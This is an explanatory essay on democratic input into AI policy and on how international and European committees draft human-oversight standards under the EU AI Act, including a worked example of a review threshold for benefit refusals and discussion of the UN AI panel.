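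*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tests AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. Most of the 746 people in the main study preferred to take part directly, but the agents did better than a simpler method in which people gave their views to a single AI model. They closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between that method and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. However, an agent had more influence when its owner told it to talk more or cooperate less, so people who know how to instruct software would have more say over the rules for AI that affect everyone. Prabhu recommends using the agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

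### Who has to respond

OpenAI's staff decided which of the public's suggestions to accept. They separated clarifications, where participants agreed with a principle but the wording was unclear, from changes to the principles themselves. The company adopted some proposals, deferred others, and declined some on principle or because they were not feasible. It was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI did not adopt proposals on political content tailored to an audience or on erotica for adults.

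OpenAI had a serious reason to be careful, because someone who judges a single political message cannot see what millions of tailored messages would do to an election. But participants had no chance to hear and answer that argument, as they would have in a deliberative poll, and the company did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI lists both problems among the survey's limitations and adds that a process with so many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy.

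Critics of company consultations object that the company picks the subject, pays for the event and can ignore the answers. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that involving the public would align AI with what people expect, ease their anxiety and boost adoption. A company could want less anxiety and more adoption without wanting to align AI with what people expect. The Stanford lab's figures from its forums with Meta, which sells AI products including AI glasses, give some support to this worry. In all ten national samples between 2023 and 2025, participants were more positive about AI's effect on their lives after deliberating, with increases ranging from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey.

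The organisers can answer part of this objection. For the Industry-Wide Forum, outside bodies including the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics at Ashoka University checked the briefing materials for balance, and some provided experts. The forum on AI glasses made participants more hostile to glasses that record without permission and less willing to do without rules, results a manufacturer is unlikely to have wanted. Meta argues that agents are spreading quickly and that companies need to know what people expect of them. Without a consultation, staff would decide the same questions themselves.

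The objection that companies can ignore the answers is harder to rebut. Meta's account of the Industry-Wide Forum lists what participants wanted but names no product that any of the companies changed as a result. Publishing the findings does let outsiders check later whether the companies acted on them. *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, compares the purposes, designs and outcomes of projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

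Public bodies can ignore people too. The Stanford lab's 254 participants discussed the Colorado AI Act, but the legislature had no duty to consider their views. The law was already under pressure from industry and Washington during their discussions. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes a federal lawsuit against the Act, a stay of its enforcement, and a working group whose proposal became the basis for a narrower law.

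Local governments may find it easier to respond. Snohomish County, Washington, asked 40 randomly selected residents how it should use AI. They met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Forty people are too few to measure public opinion precisely, but an assembly like this writes proposals, and people can publicly ask the officials who would have to carry them out what happened to each one.

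Two recent proposals would give citizens more power over AI companies. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, wants a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans to select three constitutions for AI models every two years. The council's choice would have real force because companies that ignored it would lose access to federal contracts that require one of the three. But its members would all be American, although people everywhere use the models, and people from government and industry would prepare the council's training. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. This assembly could better claim to speak for people in small countries, but its independence also means that no government has promised to enforce its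 decisions.

A more modest requirement is that decision-makers respond to the public's recommendations. The parliament of the German-speaking community of Belgium, which has fewer than 80,000 people, already has this duty. Since 2019, a permanent citizens' council there has set up assemblies of randomly chosen residents. Parliament can reject an assembly's recommendations, but it must debate them with the members in public and give reasons for any rejection, which the members can dispute.

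## Writing the result into standards and keeping it open to challenge

A clause may promise benefits claimants a review by a human who can replace a program's result. To build that program, an engineer also needs to know what the reviewer must see, how quickly the program must stop when someone objects, and how to test whether reviewers notice mistakes. Technical standards supply these details. Companies follow them voluntarily, but under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company following the official European standards meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight in Article 14.

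### How committees make a standard

ISO and the IEC, two worldwide organisations, write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain. The ISO/IEC Directives (2026) divide the work into stages.

1. *Proposal.* A national body, the committee's secretariat or certain international organisations can propose a standard. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote must agree, and in a large committee at least five must promise to supply experts.
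2. *Drafting.* A working group writes the text. National bodies appoint most of its experts, who formally act in a personal capacity and not as their country's representatives.
3. *Committee draft.* National bodies on the committee comment until they reach consensus. Committees may skip this stage, according to Standards Norway.
4. *Enquiry.* All ISO members get 12 weeks to comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Participating members must vote, as ISO explains.
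5. *Approval.* The members vote on a final draft, unless the enquiry led to no technical changes.

If a project has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, the organisations cancel it, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

Suppose 40 participating members and 20 others vote on a draft. It passes with 27 participating members in favour, even if the remaining 13 vote against it because they want a human to make every decision.

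"Consensus" here means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and the committee's chair judges whether it exists. This is much weaker than Rawls's overlapping consensus, since a member can stop objecting without finding any reason to support the text. Consensus also depends on whose interests count as important. Organisations with liaison status, such as an international consumer federation, can comment but not vote. Under the Directives, a committee should not assume that their refusal to back a draft is sustained opposition.

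The European procedure began with a political request in May 2023, when the European Commission asked two regional organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the AI Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the texts. National bodies then collect comments and vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more. JTC 21 can also adopt SC 42's standards, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025). Following a standard gives companies the presumption of compliance only after the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

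National standards bodies must adopt a finished European standard unchanged, as stated on the cover of the logging draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). They must also withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. A parliament can still pass stricter laws for its own agencies where EU law allows, but the national standards body cannot publish a conflicting standard.

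### Where the oversight standards stand

SC 42's document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for public comment until 16 February 2026. It offers guidance, so following it would not be enough to show compliance with the AI Act.

JTC 21 planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, but later split it. ISS, Serbia's standards body, dates its approval of the separate oversight project to 11 March 2026. The draft, prEN 18229-3, was open for comment until 7 October 2026. The Commission had wanted the AI standards in the first half of 2025. To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided to let drafts go straight to publication after a successful enquiry vote, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. This removes the final vote, which would have taken place after the working group had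 dealt with the comments. In the meantime, companies in Spain can use the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the national AI regulator, which intends to update it as the standards develop.

### A threshold that looks technical

The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives an idea of what the European draft has to settle. It has headings on how fast a person must react, what to do if it is technically impossible for people to intervene in real time, and how much risk may remain. It also distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. For benefit claims, intervention after an alert could mean that a caseworker reads a refusal only if the program flags it as doubtful, and somebody would have to decide how doubtful a refusal must be to be flagged.

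Let *p* be the program's estimate that a refusal is wrong, *c* the share of wrong refusals that a caseworker corrects, *R* the cost of one review, and *H* the harm of a wrongful refusal, expressed in euros. If the caseworker spoils no correct results, a review is worth its cost when *pcH* > *R*, which gives a threshold of

*p* = *R* / (*cH*).

Suppose a review costs €40 and caseworkers correct half of the wrong refusals they read. The program makes 10,000 refusals. It estimates a 2% chance of error for 6,000 of them, 10% for 3,000 and 30% for 1,000. If these estimates are right, 720 refusals are wrong.

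| Harm of a wrongful refusal | Threshold | Files read | Errors corrected | Errors left | Cost of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €2,000 | 4% | 4,000 | 300 | 420 | €160,000 |
| €400 | 20% | 1,000 | 150 | 570 | €40,000 |

An engineer can measure the cost of a review and how many errors caseworkers correct, but no experiment can measure how much a wrongful refusal harms a woman who cannot work. Whoever chooses 4% or 20% has made a judgment about that harm, perhaps without noticing. A Kantian would also object that a claimant is owed a hearing even if her file falls below the threshold. The draft minimum partly meets this objection because she could still ask for a review. The threshold would then determine only which files a caseworker reads without being asked.

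Even a checklist involves such choices. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that a standard could specify overseers' skills or limit how long they work without a break, and that such a list has no natural end. An earlier report from SC 42 suggested that a system automating human work should do no worse than people. But a program can be faster than officials but less accurate, and if the officials are careless, the comparison requires little of the program.

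### Who takes part

About 40 of ISO's more than 170 national members participate fully in SC 42, and only a handful of those are African. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of JTC 21. More than half worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten came from civil society. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is not a neutral source, but *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also reports that the vast majority of participants represent the AI industry and have technical backgrounds.

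It makes sense to have many engineers on such a committee, because a requirement protects nobody if it can't be implemented. But engineers are less well placed to decide how much a wrongful refusal matters. European product standards traditionally dealt with safety. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the EU had never before used them to certify that a product respects fundamental rights.

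The rules of standards bodies make it hard for people affected by AI to take part. An organisation that wants liaison status at ISO or the IEC must be multinational and non-profit, and needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating members that vote. An association of disability claimants in one country would have to work through its national body instead, and would need somebody with time to follow a technical project for three years. Experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) identified time, the complexity and opacity of the process, and industry's dominance as barriers to civil society in Europe. The EU funds a few organisations to speak for consumers and workers in standards committees, but they have no vote.

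Free access to a draft does not ensure public participation. DIN, the German standards body, charges at least €105.20 for a copy of the European oversight draft, while its British counterpart, BSI, lets people read drafts and comment online for free. BSI's page for this draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, showed four comments. Each could contain many points, and experts can comment through their committees, but four comments are little evidence that the public knew about the draft.

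Poorer countries face the same barriers with less money. ISO pays for some travel and pairs new members with experienced ones, but a ministry with two AI specialists may need both at home. A country can also vote on a draft that nobody from that country helped write.

### Requiring disclosure instead of an answer

*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) proposes a way for standards bodies to avoid making these value choices. It first considers two alternatives. A committee could answer the hard questions itself, but it has no democratic authority to do that. Or it could adopt the existing consensus in laws and treaties, which is often too vague to settle them.

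ISO has usually relied on existing consensus. When it began work on ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility, a consumer policy committee wanted a text that companies could be certified against. An advisory group with members from business, labour and civil society warned that ISO "does not have the authority or legitimacy to set social obligations". ISO published guidance instead. Even then, drafters nearly misstated international environmental law, and governments had to intervene.

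Laux and colleagues found similar caution in SC 42's work. The committee declined to define fairness in a 2021 report on bias and did not advocate any set of values in a 2022 report on ethics. ISO/IEC 42001, which companies can be certified against, calls for "meaningful" human oversight but largely leaves organisations to make the value choices. A benefits agency could probably get the same certificate whether it set its threshold at 20% or 4%.

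Under their proposal, "ethical disclosure by default", a standard would specify which tests a company must run and what it must document and publish. Agencies that use the system, people affected by it, their lawyers, civil society groups and regulators could all request the results. Local institutions with the authority to make value choices would then set the thresholds. For the benefits program, the supplier would have to report how often the system is wrong for each group of claimants, how many errors reviewers catch, and what happens at each threshold. One country could set its threshold at 4% and another at 20%, and citizens of both could see the difference.

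One objection to disclosure is that it leaves the work to the people affected. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosures usually fail because people do not read them or cannot use what they read. A woman with a back injury who has just lost her income is unlikely to study error rates. New York's law on hiring software also relies on notices, but few employers have posted them.

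The objection is weaker if somebody else reads the documents. One lawyer or journalist who finds a high error rate can help thousands of claimants. If Michigan had published tests of its fraud program before using it, people could have challenged the program without waiting for an audit. But this depends on a country having such lawyers and journalists, and a court or regulator that will act on what they find.

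The word "local" raises a further problem, because the institution closest to the decision is often the agency that bought the program, and it may want a high threshold to save money. Laux and colleagues themselves warn that when standards leave hard questions open, frontline staff may get the blame even though they had little influence over the system. Disclosure could make this worse, since a manager can say that the caseworker had received the test results.

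Disclosure therefore works better in addition to a fixed minimum than in place of one. The draft minimum would still guarantee a review. Beyond that, the standard would prescribe the tests, an elected body would choose the threshold and publish its reasons, and a regulator would have to read the results even if nobody complained.

### What the United Nations can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments. The panel has 40 members from every region, who serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay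 against. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, one of which includes cultural flourishing and autonomy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel found that more than 40 governance frameworks already exist, but they are inconsistent and hardly anyone tests whether they work, as WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports. It also found that many developing countries depend on systems they cannot inspect or adapt. Errors in machine translation can affect diagnoses in some languages, so a stroke program's error rate in German may be a poor guide to its safety in Hausa. Most countries, including rich ones, also lack the expertise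 to assess the most capable models, a serious problem for any scheme that relies on disclosure to local authorities.

The panel's role is to provide scientific information, not to regulate, and it plans a fuller report for 2027, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. Neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue can impose limits. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. In the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres described the panel's report as a reference point for that discussion.

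Better evidence could still change the limits. If the UN's AI panel compared how many errors reviewers catch under different arrangements, governments could argue about values using the same figures. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but governments use assessments only if these take account of political realities. The US vote against the panel's membership suggests that meeting both needs will be hard, especially since the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

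### Regional routes

The African Union already has a binding limit in its Malabo Convention on cyber security and data protection, adopted in 2014 and in force since June 2023. Under the convention, nobody should be subject to a decision with serious effects based solely on automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of them. The wording resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, and an older European directive probably influenced both. Only about 15 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the convention when it took effect, and many of them have small data-protection authorities or none. The Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 covers more countries and puts more emphasis on African languages and traditions, but it is not binding.

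ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has chosen voluntary guidance. Its 2024 *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* advises companies to match the degree of human involvement to how likely and how severe the harm could be. For example, a company could keep a human in charge of diagnoses and automate film recommendations. The guide leaves countries free to differ, which suits an organisation whose members include democracies, one-party states and a military regime. But a person wrongly refused a loan cannot enforce it. According to Reuters, ASEAN sent a draft to technology companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment.

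Regional organisations may reach agreement more easily because fewer governments take part, and they can write about languages and institutions that their members share. But they still face disagreement within countries, and a region without its own AI industry has to persuade foreign suppliers to change their products.

### A checklist for legitimacy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). *Input legitimacy* comes from people's participation in making a rule, and *output legitimacy* from how well the rule solves their problems. In a 2013 article on the European Union, Vivien Schmidt added *throughput legitimacy*, the quality of the process between the two, such as whether it is open, accountable and fair. She argued that strong participation can partly compensate for weak results, and strong results for weak participation.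 In her view, a good procedure cannot compensate for weakness in either, but a bad one can discredit both.

The table applies a checklist of five questions, drawn from this account, to JTC 21 and to the UN panel together with the Global Dialogue.

| Question | JTC 21 | UN panel and Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the people affected have a hearing? (input) | Barely. They can comment, but industry experts dominate the drafting | Partly. Members come from every region, but benefit claimants and patients have no seat of their own |
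| Was the procedure open, with reasons? (throughput) | Partly. Drafts are public, but working documents are not | Mostly. The panel publishes its findings, so outsiders can check them |
| Does the result work? (output) | Unknown until inspectors test whether overseers catch errors | Too early to tell. The test is whether governments use the evidence |
| Can dissenters appeal? (throughput) | National bodies can, and EU governments can object to a listed standard. A claimant needs a court | Nobody is bound, so there is no decision to appeal. Governments can ignore the report |
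| When does somebody review it? (throughput and output) | At least every five years | The panel reports every year |

JTC 21 is weakest on the first question, and according to Schmidt, better transparency alone would not fix this. A complaint about the committee's transparency has reached the European Ombudsman. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, argues more broadly that the AI Act relies too much on private governance. But some of the committee's decisions need less legitimacy than others. Engineers can reasonably settle how an override function works or how to test for automation bias. They have no comparable claim to decide whether a wrongful refusal counts as €400 or €2,000 of harm, so a parliament should make that choice after hearing claimants. The UN panel has enough legitimacy to give that parliament evidence, but not to choose for it.

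European courts offer another way to challenge a standard. In 2016, in a dispute over stone used in an Irish building, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that it can interpret them. In March 2024, in a case about toy safety, it ruled that the public interest requires access to such standards. A claimant could therefore ask a court whether the agency has read the oversight standard correctly. Going to court is slow and expensive, so she also needs the ordinary review that the draft minimum provides.

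Five years is a long time between reviews of an AI standard, since suppliers may replace their models several times in that time. A drafter can put test methods in the standard and leave thresholds to a separate document that a parliament or regulator revises every year. A new model or an audit showing that reviewers miss most errors should also trigger an earlier review. A high rate of successful appeals, like the one in Australia's disability scheme, could do the same. The agency would then have to re-examine its rules without waiting for another claimant to complain.
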